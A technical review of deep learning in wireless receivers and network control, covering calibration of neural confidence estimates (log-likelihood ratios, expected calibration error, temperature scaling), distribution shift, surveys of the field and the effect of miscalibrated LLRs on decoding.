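# Deep Learning in Wireless Links and Network Control: Reliability and the Use of Uncertainty Estimates

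## Background: learned components in a radio link and the meaning of calibrated confidence

Deep learning in wireless communications uses neural networks for tasks that hand-designed algorithms have traditionally done, from recovering the bits in a distorted radio signal to dividing a network's capacity among its users. Most of these neural networks output a confidence with each answer, either as a probability or as a number that can be converted into one. Other parts of the system use this confidence to make decisions. An error-correcting decoder gives some bits more weight than others, a scheduler chooses a faster or slower data rate, and a supervising program may switch off the neural network and use the conventional algorithm as a fallback. A neural network can be right most of the time and still attach badly wrong confidence to its answers, and this error then affects every component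 that relies on that confidence.

The physical layer is the part of a communication system that turns bits into radio signals and back. In *An Introduction to Deep Learning for the Physical Layer*, O'Shea and Hoydis (2017) proposed treating the transmitter, channel and receiver as one neural network and training it to reproduce its own input. They did not expect much gain where the standard mathematical models of a channel fit, because engineers already have algorithms for those models that are often provably optimal. They hoped for gains where the models leave out real effects, such as non-linear amplifiers, and where there is also no exact formula for the right confidence.

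### One data block through a receiver

Before a phone sends a block of data to a base station, it appends a checksum, adds redundancy with a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, and turns the coded bits into symbols, according to *5 Physical Layer*, a chapter of the general 5G radio description from 3GPP, the body that writes the mobile standards. A symbol is one point from a fixed grid in the plane of a wave's amplitude and phase. A grid of 16 points (16-QAM) carries four bits per symbol. A grid of 256 points carries eight, but the points are closer together. The phone sends the symbols in slots, normally of 14 time steps, across many parallel frequencies.

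At least one of the time steps carries pilots, which are symbols the base station knows in advance. The base station compares the pilots it received with those the phone sent to estimate how the channel weakened and rotated the signal at those positions. It then interpolates between those positions and smooths the result to remove noise. *EqDeepRx* (Honkala, Korpi and colleagues, 2026), a receiver design from Nokia Bell Labs, replaces the fixed smoothing filter with a small neural network and keeps the rest of this channel estimation conventional.

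Next, in equalization, the receiver uses the channel estimate to undo the distortion and, where several antennas transmit at once, to separate their streams. This involves matrix inversions, which a neural network can imitate only with a great deal of computation, so Honkala and colleagues keep classical equalizers for this step. They run two in parallel, one of which accounts for interference from neighbouring cells. The two outputs are close when there is no interference and differ widely when there is a lot, so the neural detector that follows can use the difference as a measure of interference.

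Equalized symbols rarely land exactly on a grid point. From where each one fell, the demapper computes a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) for every bit that the symbol carries:

$$L = \log\frac{\Pr(\text{bit}=0 \mid \text{received symbol})}{\Pr(\text{bit}=1 \mid \text{received symbol})}$$

The sign gives the likelier value, here 0 for a positive LLR, and the size gives the confidence. Solving for the probability of the likelier value gives

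$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|L|}}$$

so an LLR of 2 means about 88% and an LLR of 5 about 99.3%. At 0 the bit is a coin toss. Conventions differ between papers. Gansekoele, Balatsoukas-Stimming and colleagues (2024), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Simultaneous Demapping of QAM and APSK Constellations*, put the 1 on top, because the sigmoid function (the curve in the second formula) then turns the LLR directly into the probability of a 1. Only the sign flips.

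A conventional demapper gets its LLRs from distances. The usual approximation, which ul haq, Lacruz and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Deep Learning-Based Block Demapping for mmWave MIMO Systems*, take as their benchmark, comes down to

$$L \approx \frac{d_1^2 - d_0^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $d_0$ is the distance from the received symbol to the nearest grid point that stands for a 0 in this bit, $d_1$ the same for a 1, and $\sigma^2$ the noise power. Suppose the grid has only two points, +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1, the received value is 0.5, and the noise power is 1. The squared distances are 0.25 and 2.25, the LLR is 2, and the receiver should be 88% sure of a 0. Now suppose the receiver has put the noise power at half its true value. It computes an LLR of 4, which means 98%. The decision is the same and the confidence is wrong, with no neural network anywhere in sight.

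Ul Haq and colleagues list several causes of such errors in real hardware, including phase noise from oscillators, amplifier distortion that grows with signal power, and imperfect channel estimates. All of these violate the formula's assumption of plain Gaussian noise. A neural demapper instead learns from examples how to map received symbols to LLRs. Training typically minimizes cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. In principle, a neural demapper with enough data therefore learns correct LLRs for the conditions it trained on, but minimizing this loss does not ensure correct LLRs under other conditions.

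The LDPC decoder processes the LLRs of a whole block together. When the received bits violate the code's parity checks, bits with large LLR magnitudes outweigh those with small ones. Incorrect magnitudes can therefore cause decoding to fail when correct ones would have let it succeed.

Neural networks take over different amounts of this chain. Some designs learn the transmitter and receiver together, following O'Shea and Hoydis. Because these designs change the transmitted signal, they fit poorly with existing standards and leave little room for fallback, as ul haq and colleagues point out. Other designs replace one or several receiver stages. A neural receiver is a network that replaces some or all of channel estimation, equalization and demapping, usually leaving the decoder and checksum unchanged. Gansekoele and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between accuracy and flexibility.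 They note that a network with one hard-coded grid works only for that grid, and that covering a current satellite broadcasting standard this way would take at least 118 networks.

### Checksums, retransmissions and two reliability targets

After decoding, the receiver recomputes the checksum, a cyclic redundancy check, over the whole block. 3GPP's *6.2.1 Transport block CRC attachment* sets its length at 24 bits, or 16 for short blocks. If the output of a failed decoding behaved like random bits, a wrong block would pass the 16-bit check about once in 65,000 failures and the 24-bit check about once in 17 million. A decoding error therefore almost always results in a missing block rather than wrong data. The base station then schedules a retransmission, which can include additional coded bits of the same block, and the receiver tries again using the old and new LLRs together. The result for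 the application is a delay or, if the attempts run out, a loss. Safety protocols above the radio link add their own checks.

The block error rate (BLER) is the share of blocks that the receiver fails to decode. Simulations measure it by comparing the decoded bits with the transmitted ones. Honkala and colleagues, for example, count a block as received only if the two match. A receiver in the field doesn't know the transmitted bits, so it can only use the checksum to detect errors.

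Ordinary mobile links run at a high BLER, around 10%. A phone regularly sends the base station a channel quality indicator, a report on how fast a transmission its link can bear. The 4G definition, reprinted on the specification website itecspec as *7.2.3 Channel Quality Indicator (CQI) definition*, requires the phone to report the highest setting at which a block would fail with probability no more than 0.1. The 5G conformance test in itecspec's *6.2 Reporting of Channel Quality Indicator (CQI)* also centres on 10%. This target makes sense because a slower, safer rate would waste capacity on the nine blocks in ten that get through anyway, and retransmission handles the tenth.

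Ultra-reliable low-latency communication (URLLC), the 5G service class for traffic that must almost always arrive within a tight deadline, cannot work like that. ETSI's *TR 138 913 V19.0.0* (2025), the European edition of 3GPP's requirements for 5G radio, sets a general target of delivering a 32-byte packet within 1 ms with probability $1-10^{-5}$, which allows one packet in 100,000 to fail or arrive late. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0* accordingly provides a separate channel quality table for a BLER target of $10^{-5}$.

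The two error rates differ by a factor of 10,000. Retransmission could in principle close the gap, since five independent attempts that each fail 10% of the time would all fail only once in 100,000. But every attempt takes time, and as IEEE's *Ultra Reliable Low Latency Communication* explains, a budget of one millisecond is too short for this. ETSI's 4 ms latency target for ordinary broadband includes average retransmission delay; the corresponding average for URLLC is 0.5 ms. A car that sends 50 messages a second, the rate in ETSI's highway scenario, would lose one about every 33 minutes at a failure rate of one in 100,000, compared with five every second on the first attempt at 10%.

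### Decisions above the link

The checksum detects errors in the data, but the network has no equivalent check on its choices about how to send that data. Neural networks are starting to make those choices too.

In link adaptation, the base station chooses the modulation and the amount of redundancy based on what it knows of the channel. By the time it acts on a phone's measurement, the channel has changed, so a good prediction is more useful than an accurate but outdated measurement. *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* (2026) reports that 3GPP's Release 19 moved channel prediction by a model in the phone, beam prediction and positioning from study into binding specifications.

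Beam choice matters mostly at high frequencies, where a base station transmits in narrow beams and has to find the best one for each phone. Measuring every beam takes time, so a learned predictor uses measurements of a few to infer the rest, or to infer which beam will be best a moment later. *Generalizable and Robust Beam Prediction for 6G Networks* (2026) notes that most studies judge these predictors by top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the predicted best beam is actually the best. This figure does not take confidence into account. 3GPP's *TS 38.214 V19.1.0* (2025), a draft specification for Release 19, has the phone report its predicted beams in ranked order or with predicted signal strengths. The base station can also request a count of how many recent predictions included at least one of the beams the phone later measured as best, but this count does not show how confident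 the phone is in its current prediction.

The scheduler decides which user transmits when, on which frequencies and at what rate. Slicing reserves shares of the network over longer periods for different services, such as a factory's robots and its visitors' phones. A learned component here might forecast demand or link quality, and how much capacity to hold in reserve depends on how wrong the forecast could be. *Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists work on uncertainty for traffic prediction, network quality estimation and scheduling. In an Open RAN, a radio access network with open interfaces, control applications from different suppliers can run side by side, so the program that acts on a forecast may come from a different company than the forecasting model.

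### What calibrated confidence means

Mobile engineers checked stated probabilities against outcomes well before neural networks came along. A phone's channel quality report in effect gives a data rate at which about one block in ten is expected to fail. In the itecspec conformance test, the phone passes if the 10% failure rate falls between its median reported setting and a neighbouring one.

Calibration is the general version of this: agreement between the probability a model states and the frequency with which the event occurs. Cohen, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction*, write the condition for a predicted answer $\hat y$ to an input $x$ as

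$$\Pr\big(y=\hat y \mid p(\hat y \mid x)=\pi\big)=\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi\in[0,1]$$

If a receiver is calibrated, 88% of the bits to which it assigns 88% confidence should be correct. Their example is a radio on shared spectrum that has to pick one of four channels. One predictor gives the channels probabilities of 90%, 2%, 5% and 3%, and another gives 30%, 20%, 25% and 25%. Both favour the first channel, but with the second set of probabilities the radio might do better not to transmit, to avoid interfering with licensed users. Determining which predictor is calibrated requires comparing the probabilities with actual outcomes.

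Receivers with the same accuracy can differ widely in calibration. Suppose three receivers make identical decisions on the same 1,000 bits but report different confidence in them. Each gets 760 of the 800 bits received with a strong signal right (95%) and 140 of the 200 received with a faded signal (70%), for a total of 900.

| Receiver | Confidence on the 800 strong bits (95% right) | Confidence on the 200 faded bits (70% right) | ECE |
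|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 0 |
| B | 99% | 90% | 0.072 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The last column is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency. To compute it one sorts $N$ decisions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and compares, in each bin, the share of right answers with the average confidence. *Bayesian Active Meta-Learning for Few Pilot Demodulation and Equalization* (2021) applies the formula to radio demodulation:

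$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

For receiver B, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.072. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for the same bins. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the diagram covers the whole confidence range, while the ECE reduces calibration to a single value.

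Suppose the system falls back to a conventional receiver whenever confidence drops below 80%. With A's confidence values, this rule flags all 200 faded bits, which include 60 of the 100 errors. With B's or C's, it flags nothing. C has a perfect ECE because it assigns every bit the overall average accuracy, which is correct on average but doesn't distinguish a strong signal from a faded one. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone can act on a model's confidence.

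The standard repair for a model like B is temperature scaling. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommended it after finding that miscalibration in newer networks got worse even as their classification errors fell. The method divides every LLR by the same number, the temperature, which is chosen to best fit held-out data. (In a classifier with more than two classes, it divides the logits, the raw scores before they are converted into probabilities.) A temperature above 1 means the model was overconfident. The receiver that halved its noise power has a temperature of exactly 2.

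Receiver B's LLRs have magnitudes of about 4.6 and 2.2, and the best temperature is about 1.7. Dividing the LLRs by this temperature lowers the stated confidences to 94% and 79% and the ECE to about 0.026. No decision changes, because dividing by a positive number does not change an LLR's sign. The stated confidence for the faded bits is still nine points higher than their accuracy, since a single temperature cannot correct two groups whose LLRs are off by different factors.

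*VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2019 evaluation in which recalibrated models, including those using temperature scaling, were less well calibrated than earlier reports had claimed. It also cites a 2021 comparison in which some newer architectures combined high accuracy with good calibration, so overconfidence is common in neural networks but not inevitable. In wireless systems, researchers have tried recalibration on modulation classification and resource allocation. *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* (2026) cautions that these methods offer no guarantee that holds without assumptions about the data, and that they may perform worse when calibration data are scarce. Conformal prediction also uses held-out data, but to build sets of answers that contain the true one with a chosen probability. Cohen and colleagues show that this coverage is guaranteed if the held-out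 data and the new case are exchangeable, which means roughly that their order makes no difference.

### Noise, missing training data and distribution shift

When a received symbol falls halfway between two grid points, noise has made it ambiguous. More training would not help, and 50% is the correct confidence. A receiver should also have low confidence on a kind of channel absent from its training data, because many settings of its internal weights fit that data about equally well but give different outputs for the new channel. Training data from that kind of channel would resolve the difference. Uncertainty from noise is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from lack of training data is called epistemic.

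A single network with one set of weights has no good way to express epistemic uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues attribute much overconfidence to this, because ordinary training on scarce data keeps only the best setting of the weights and ignores other plausible ones. Bayesian learning averages over many plausible settings. An ensemble is a cruder version of the same idea, which trains several networks and uses their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. If ten networks all give a bit a 50% chance of being 1, the uncertainty comes from noise. If five are 99% sure the bit is 0 and five are 99% sure it is 1, the average is still 50%, but the uncertainty comes from having too little training data.

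Epistemic uncertainty matters most under distribution shift, when the conditions a model meets in use differ from those it trained on. Such shifts are common in radio. Honkala and colleagues trained their receiver on a simulated urban channel with speeds of up to 35 m/s and tested it without retraining on other simulated channels, which is a mild shift. ETSI's highway scenario has average vehicle speeds of up to 250 km/h, about 69 m/s, well above any speed in the training data. Training in simulation can also cause shift. According to ul haq and colleagues, a network trained only on synthetic data may do well in the laboratory but fail on a real link, because simulators cannot fully capture hardware drift, interference and the scattering at a particular site. A temperature fitted before the shift does not help much, since it corrects the errors of the old conditions.

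*When Does a Neural Receiver Help?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a neural receiver can fail. In a hard failure, the output has the wrong dimensions for the symbol grid in use, so the receiver delivers no usable bits and any software check would detect the problem. In a silent failure, the output has the usual shape and size, but the receiver assigns high confidence to wrong bits. The checksum still rejects the resulting blocks, but only after decoding, and a packet with a one-millisecond deadline is usually lost if its block is rejected.

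## What surveys of deep learning for the physical layer say about reliability

Most of the research covered here follows the 2017 proposal by O'Shea and Hoydis to train a transmitter and receiver together as a single neural network, an autoencoder. In their first test, the autoencoder sent one of 16 messages (four bits) as seven numbers, and the channel added Gaussian noise to each number. They compared it with the Hamming (7,4) code, a classical code that turns four bits into seven. The autoencoder's block error rate (BLER) equalled that of the Hamming code with maximum-likelihood decoding, the best decoder for that code, although O'Shea and Hoydis had built no knowledge of coding into the network.

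The receiving half of the autoencoder outputs a probability for each of the 16 messages. O'Shea and Hoydis took the most probable message and counted the errors, so their evaluation used the ranking of the probabilities but not their values. They also raised another reliability problem, which is that a learned system should work at any signal-to-noise ratio, regardless of the one it was trained at, but in their experience generally did not. They asked for shared datasets because radio researchers had nothing like the standard image collections of computer vision.

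### Re-running the first decoding example

Akrout, Mezghani and colleagues (2023), in *From Multilayer Perceptron to GPT*, revisited this example because they thought researchers were judging neural networks on accuracy alone. O'Shea and Hoydis had trained their autoencoder at a single ratio of bit energy to noise, 7 dB, and tested it from −4 to 8 dB. Akrout and colleagues trained five autoencoders, one each at −4, 0, 5, 7 and 8 dB, and tested them all over the same range.

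In all five, the block error rate (BLER) fell steadily as the signal improved. Training in heavier noise gave lower error rates across the whole range, so 7 dB was not the best choice. This seems to conflict with O'Shea and Hoydis's warning that training in heavy noise hides structure that matters in cleaner conditions, though 8 dB may be too noisy for the effect to appear.

Akrout and colleagues doubt that these curves show much ability to generalize. They calculated how much the received signal's distribution at each test level overlaps with the distribution at 7 dB. The overlap was 94% at 8 dB, 89% at 5 dB, 63% at 0 dB and 46% at −4 dB. They conclude that the distribution shift is minimal and the task is easy, and they compare the Gaussian channel to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits now considered too simple to impress computer scientists.

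These percentages understate the shift because they match the overlap for one received number, and the receiver gets seven per message. For all seven together, the overlap between 7 dB and −4 dB is only about 3%. A likelier explanation for the smooth curves is that a decision rule learned at 7 dB is still right at −4 dB. With equally likely messages in Gaussian noise, the best decision is the message nearest to the received point, however strong the noise.

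The right confidence, however, depends on the noise. Noise power at −4 dB is 12.6 times the noise power at 7 dB. At −4 dB, a network that had learned the exact probabilities for 7 dB would overstate all its log-odds by that factor, so correcting them would require a temperature of 12.6. If the correct probabilities of two competing messages were 62% and 38%, the network would give the first 99.8%. Neither paper measured this overconfidence, and it does not show up in the BLER because the most probable message stays the same.

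Akrout and colleagues report that decoding did break down when they changed the kind of channel, either by correlating the noise or by adding Rayleigh fading, in which reflections randomly strengthen and weaken the signal. They give no error rates for either case. O'Shea and Hoydis had already found that even an autoencoder trained for a fading channel struggled to match a conventional link. It outperformed the link only after they added a stage that estimates the channel and undoes its effect.

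Akrout and colleagues wrongly write that the autoencoder had a lower BLER than the Hamming code and that O'Shea and Hoydis credited this to a learned "coding gain". O'Shea and Hoydis reported that the autoencoder only matched the code under maximum-likelihood decoding. They mentioned coding gain for a different autoencoder, which sent eight bits as eight numbers and beat uncoded transmission, and they added that a fair comparison would need a stronger competitor. This error does not affect the criticism of testing on Gaussian noise alone.

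Akrout and colleagues propose guidelines that give equal weight to accuracy, generalization, latency and complexity. Under these guidelines, researchers should test a network on data from both inside and outside its training distribution, for instance at a different user speed. They should also consider where the training data comes from and how much effort it takes to adapt the network in the field. A network with a fixed input size cannot handle even a change in the number of users, so the input is usually padded to the largest size expected.

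The guidelines are based on a trade-off between accuracy and generalization. A network with too few parameters misses the structure in its data, while one with too many can fit chance patterns in the training set and do worse on new data. In some very large networks, but not all, test error falls again as the network grows. Akrout and colleagues therefore want researchers to tie each result to a specific architecture. A lower error from one network in a few scenarios does not show that learned decoding beats classical decoding. The guidelines do not cover confidence, so a network could do well on all four criteria even with a temperature of 12.6.

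### Four surveys from 2025 and 2026

*Robust Deep Learning-Based Physical Layer Communications* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews training methods meant to keep performance steady when conditions change. *Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Receiver* (Doha and Abdelhadi, 2025) covers the receiver stage by stage. *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (Elfikky, Rezki and colleagues, 2026) covers autoencoder-based links, including some trained by reinforcement learning, but leaves the uses of reinforcement learning above the physical layer to other surveys. *Integrated Radio Sensing Capabilities for 6G Networks* (Shatov, Schieler and colleagues, 2026) covers the use of radio signals to detect objects, locate transmitters and find free spectrum, which is known as radio sensing.

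| Survey | Reliability concerns | Main evidence | Treatment of calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Channels that change over time, noise and interference, unseen scenarios, costly labelled data | Published studies of training methods, and case studies | Measure robustness by bit error rate and by data rate per unit of bandwidth |
| Doha and Abdelhadi | Scarce data, distribution shift, adversarial attacks, limited computing power, older equipment, opacity | Published comparisons with conventional receivers, mostly of bit error rates | Credit one receiver with better calibration, but leave calibration off their list of challenges |
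| Elfikky and colleagues | Hardware mismatch, failure outside training conditions, latency, monitoring and updating | Published simulations and some hardware prototypes | Use "calibration" for the correction of hardware distortion |
| Shatov and colleagues | Scarce over-the-air data, unseen environments, adversarial signals, opacity, outdated datasets | Published studies, with the limitations of each | Do not list it among the limitations of 18 studies |

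Distribution shift is the only concern all four surveys share. Zhu and colleagues trace it to supervised learning's assumption that training data and field data come from the same distribution. They match six remedies to three problems (changing channels, noise and unseen scenarios), but no remedy covers all three. Transfer learning, which fine-tunes a pre-trained network on a small local dataset, helps with unseen scenarios. Deep unfolding, which turns each step of a known algorithm into a network layer, helps with noise. They don't match any of the remedies built on a mathematical model to unseen scenarios, or any of the purely data-driven ones to noise.

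Elfikky and colleagues cite the first autoencoder link on real radios. Its designers trained it in simulation with timing and frequency errors, then fine-tuned the receiver on real received signals. It still performed 1 dB worse than a conventional link. The main difficulty was that the real channel differed from the simulated one, so the link lost much of the performance it had shown in simulation.

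The shortage of measurements also weakens the tests. According to Shatov and colleagues, the most popular dataset for signal classification is still RadioML 2018.01A, although its creators acknowledge that it contains errors and advise against using it in real products. It also predates current signal standards. The survey's table of 18 studies on spectrum sensing and signal classification lists a need for validation on real signals in three entries and a lack of information on inference time or complexity in four.

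Adversarial signals differ from ordinary interference because an attacker designs them to mislead the network. Shatov and colleagues explain that a small disturbance, added to stored data or transmitted over the air, can cause a wrong classification or a false detection. In one automotive study they cite, an attacker could inject false radar information. Defences include training on disturbed signals and rejecting physically impossible results, such as a target that suddenly appears at an impossible distance. Shatov and colleagues consider this research to be at an early stage for radio. Akrout and colleagues limit the term "generalization" to unseen scenarios, so it does not cover adversarial attacks.

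The 2023 guidelines have had a limited visible effect. Elfikky and colleagues list the paper among broader surveys and summarize it in one line. The principle has spread further, and they want developers to validate receivers over many channels, speeds and interference conditions. Their own experiment, however, uses only a Gaussian channel, which Akrout and colleagues had compared to MNIST. It compares two ways of feeding messages into an encoder, and they report complexity alongside accuracy, as the guidelines recommend. One method needs 73% fewer parameters than the other but performs 1.8 dB worse.

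Only Doha and Abdelhadi clearly separate calibration from accuracy, and they do so when summarizing a receiver by Raviv and colleagues that applies Bayesian learning to each module of a larger design. They report that this improved both calibration and bit error rate. If so, better-calibrated confidence inside the receiver can lead to better decisions at its output, so calibration would matter even to an engineer who cares only about errors.

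An earlier paper, *Quantifying Uncertainty with Probabilistic Machine Learning Modeling in Wireless Sensing* (2022), describes a Wi-Fi motion detector tested in homes that were not in its training data. In one home the detector's accuracy was high, but its predictions of motion were far more uncertain than its predictions of no motion. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. The difference does not prove poor calibration, since the uncertainty may have been justified.

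### Uncertainty classified by its source

In *Uncertainty Awareness in Wireless Communications and Sensing*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2024) consider the whole radio system, not just its neural networks. They define uncertainty as a discrepancy between what engineers know and what is true, and sort it into ten classes.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Channel | A moving object changes the signal path |
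| Noise, interference and attacks | Thermal noise, a neighbouring transmitter, jamming |
| Hardware imperfections | A non-linear amplifier or an ageing component |
| Deployment and configuration | An antenna stands slightly off its planned position |
| Timing | Clocks drift apart |
| Network topology | Devices join, leave or move |
| Available resources | A solar-powered device has less energy than expected |
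| Environment | Rain, or a crowd gathering |
| Algorithms and computation | Rounding, or an optimizer that stops at a local best |
| Data scarcity | Too few measurements to estimate the channel |

The classes overlap, and Wang and colleagues do not present them as complete. Environmental uncertainty, for example, causes several of the others. *Techniques for Dealing with Uncertainty in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2017), a review of radios that search for unused spectrum, instead divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Tracing an error to a source such as an amplifier helps an engineer decide what to repair or model, while classifying it as epistemic shows that more data would help. One source can produce both kinds. An amplifier's distortion is epistemic for a network that has not been trained on that amplifier's signals, and much of it becomes predictable after such training.

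To act on an uncertain quantity $\xi$, such as the strength of a channel, a designer first has to describe it. Wang and colleagues give two main ways. One is a region that contains all plausible values, which leads to a design for the worst case. The other is a probability distribution, which allows a requirement such as

$$\Pr\big[g(x,\xi)\le 0\big]\ge\alpha$$

where $x$ is the decision, for instance a data rate, and $g\le 0$ means that the link can carry it. With $\alpha=0.95$, the link may be in outage at most 5% of the time. If the distribution is wrong, so is the 5%. Distributionally robust optimization guards against this by imposing the requirement for every distribution within a chosen distance of the estimated one. The designer has to choose that distance, and a larger one costs more performance whenever the estimate was right after all.

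Wang and colleagues also separate four properties that other authors often treat as one. Reliability means meeting a target despite uncertainty, for example keeping outage below a limit. Robustness means that performance changes little when inputs or parameters change. Adaptivity means adjusting to new conditions, and resilience means recovering after a disruption. By these definitions, the steady performance that Zhu and colleagues look for is mainly robustness and adaptivity, which doesn't guarantee reliability, because a receiver can be robust at an error rate far too high for URLLC.

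Wang and colleagues disagree with Doha and Abdelhadi about how much of a receiver one network should replace. Doha and Abdelhadi describe a design that replaces every stage from synchronization to decoding, and argue that it eliminates the errors that one stage passes to the next. Wang and colleagues favour separate modules where fault isolation matters, because engineers can find the faulty module and replace it. Joining the stages removes the interfaces where inaccurate confidence estimates could do harm, but it also removes the log-likelihood ratios that engineers could have checked against the true bits.

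### What the literature can show about failures

Surveys are good evidence of what researchers study and what they leave out. These show that distribution shift is a common worry and that bit error rate is the usual measure of success. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they draw on overlapping papers. They cover calibration only briefly, even though Cohen and colleagues had published work on it for wireless systems by 2022. The coverage is probably brief because the researchers who design receivers and those who study uncertainty estimates write largely separate literatures.

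Surveys of this kind cannot show how often deployed models fail, because that would take records of how many blocks or decisions the models handled in service and how many went wrong. Most published studies instead report simulations or short experiments under conditions the researchers chose. Until recently there was also little deployment to record. Shatov and colleagues write that machine learning has become mainstream in physical-layer research while "practical implementations are mostly still in their infancy". Their paper was already in press by March 2026, so this judgement predates any trials reported since then. Elfikky and colleagues, writing at about the same time, cite equipment vendors' demonstrations of neural receivers in 5G-compliant testbeds. These demonstrations show that such a receiver can run with real radio hardware, but not how often it would fail on a commercial network.

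## Theory: how wrong confidence harms decoding and resource allocation

Records of failures in service are scarce, but researchers can calculate the harm that a given error in confidence causes. They have done so for the error-correcting decoder, which weighs bits by their log-likelihood ratios (LLRs), and for an allocator that picks a radio channel by its predicted risk of outage. Most of the decoder theory is older than neural receivers but still applies to them, because a decoder's output depends only on the LLRs it gets, whether a formula or a neural network produced them.

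### The achievable rate of a decoder that trusts its LLRs

Studer (2026), in *Mitigating the BICM Loss in MIMO Receivers with Correlation-Informed Logits*, notes that most practical decoders treat incoming LLRs as exact. If the LLRs are wrong, the decoder computes with the wrong probabilities, which information theorists call mismatched decoding. Martinez, Guillén i Fàbregas and colleagues (2008), in *Bit-Interleaved Coded Modulation Revisited*, analysed the standard kind of receiver as a mismatched decoder. Its demapper outputs one LLR per bit, and its decoder scores each candidate codeword by multiplying the probabilities that the LLRs imply for its bits, which is called bit-metric decoding. The achievable rate of bit-metric decoding is the information per coded bit that can be sent almost without error, given a long enough and well-chosen code.

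Write $x=+1$ for a transmitted 0 and $x=-1$ for a transmitted 1, and let $L$ be the receiver's LLR for that bit. Studer's formula, with the temperature $T$ in place of its inverse, gives the achievable rate per bit as

$$R=\max_{T>0}\Big(1-\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2(1+e^{-xL/T})\big]\Big)$$

The logarithm acts as a penalty. At $T=1$, the penalty for an LLR of magnitude 2 is 0.18 bits if its sign is right and 3.07 bits if it is wrong. If the receiver doubles the magnitude to 4, the penalty falls to 0.03 bits for a right sign but rises to 5.80 bits for a wrong one. A bit with an LLR of magnitude 2 should be right 88% of the time, and at that accuracy the doubling raises the average penalty.

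The average penalty at $T=1$ is the cross-entropy, which neural demappers usually minimize in training. *Trainable Communication Systems* (2019) uses this to express a neural demapper's achievable rate as the information that the received symbol carries about its bits minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the true and learned bit probabilities. Training therefore raises the achievable rate directly, but only for the conditions in the training data.

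The formula also distinguishes between receivers that the expected calibration error (ECE) does not. Receivers A, B and C from the earlier calibration example made identical decisions on strong and faded bits, but their confidence differed. A's confidence matched its true accuracy on both kinds of bit, B was overconfident, and C assigned 90% confidence to every bit.

| Receiver | ECE | Rate at temperature 1 | Rate at the best temperature |
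|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.072 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| C | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

Without correction, B's LLRs are the worst of the three. Dividing B's LLRs by about 1.7 recovers most of the loss and puts B well ahead of C, even though C's ECE is perfect. B's LLRs are still larger for the strong bits, while C's have lost that distinction and rescaling cannot restore it. Ordinary mutual information between the bits and the LLRs would be as high for B as for A, because it measures the information available after an ideal correction. Studer therefore prefers the generalized version above, which accounts for miscalibration.

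Even exact LLRs can lose information. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* (2020) explains that bit-metric decoding treats the bits of one symbol as independent. Suppose that, given the received signal, two bits of a symbol are equally likely to be 00 or 11. The correct LLR of each bit is 0, so the receiver is perfectly calibrated on both, but the decoder gets no information that the two bits are equal.

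Studer simulated this loss for a link with four antennas at each end and 16-QAM. At half the maximum rate, a detector with exact LLRs needed 2.2 dB more signal than the theoretical limit. Studer proposes that the detector also report how strongly selected pairs of bits depend on each other, so that the decoder can process these dependencies as extra parity checks. In a simulated Wi-Fi-like link with 1% block loss, this method needed 1.3 dB less signal than the best conventional linear receiver tested.

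### Scaling all LLRs by the same factor

A maximum-likelihood decoder picks the codeword with the largest score $\sum_n x_n L_n$. Doubling every LLR $L_n$ doubles every score, so the decoder still picks the same codeword. Szczecinski (2011), in *Linear Correction of Mismatched L-values in BICM receivers*, concludes that scaling all LLRs by a common correction factor is useless for this decoder but may still help iterative ones.

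Long LDPC codes need an iterative decoder, because there are far too many codewords to score. It passes messages back and forth between the bits and the parity checks. Take one check on three bits, which requires an even number of 1s. From the LLRs of the first two bits, the check computes a message about the third. The sum-product algorithm uses the exact probabilities:

$$m = 2\,\operatorname{artanh}\!\Big(\tanh\tfrac{L_1}{2}\,\tanh\tfrac{L_2}{2}\Big)$$

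The cheaper min-sum algorithm keeps the product of the signs and the smaller of the two magnitudes:

$$m=\operatorname{sign}(L_1)\operatorname{sign}(L_2)\min(|L_1|,|L_2|)$$

The decoder then adds this message to the third bit's own LLR. Suppose the correct LLRs are 2, 2 and −1.5.

| Algorithm and input | Message | Sum with own LLR | Third bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-product, correct LLRs | 1.325 | −0.175 | 1 |
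| Sum-product, all LLRs doubled | 3.307 | +0.307 | 0 |
| Min-sum, correct LLRs | 2 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Min-sum, all LLRs doubled | 4 | +1 | 0 |

Doubling the input LLRs multiplies the sum-product message by about 2.5, which is enough here to change the decision on the third bit from 1 to 0. Four codewords satisfy the check. With the correct LLRs, 000 has a probability of 45%, 011 and 101 have 27% each, and 110 has under 1%. The third bit is a 1 with a probability of 54%, because 011 and 101 both end in 1, even though the most likely codeword ends in 0. Doubling the LLRs squares the relative probabilities of the codewords, which raises 000 to 58%, more than 011 and 101 combined.

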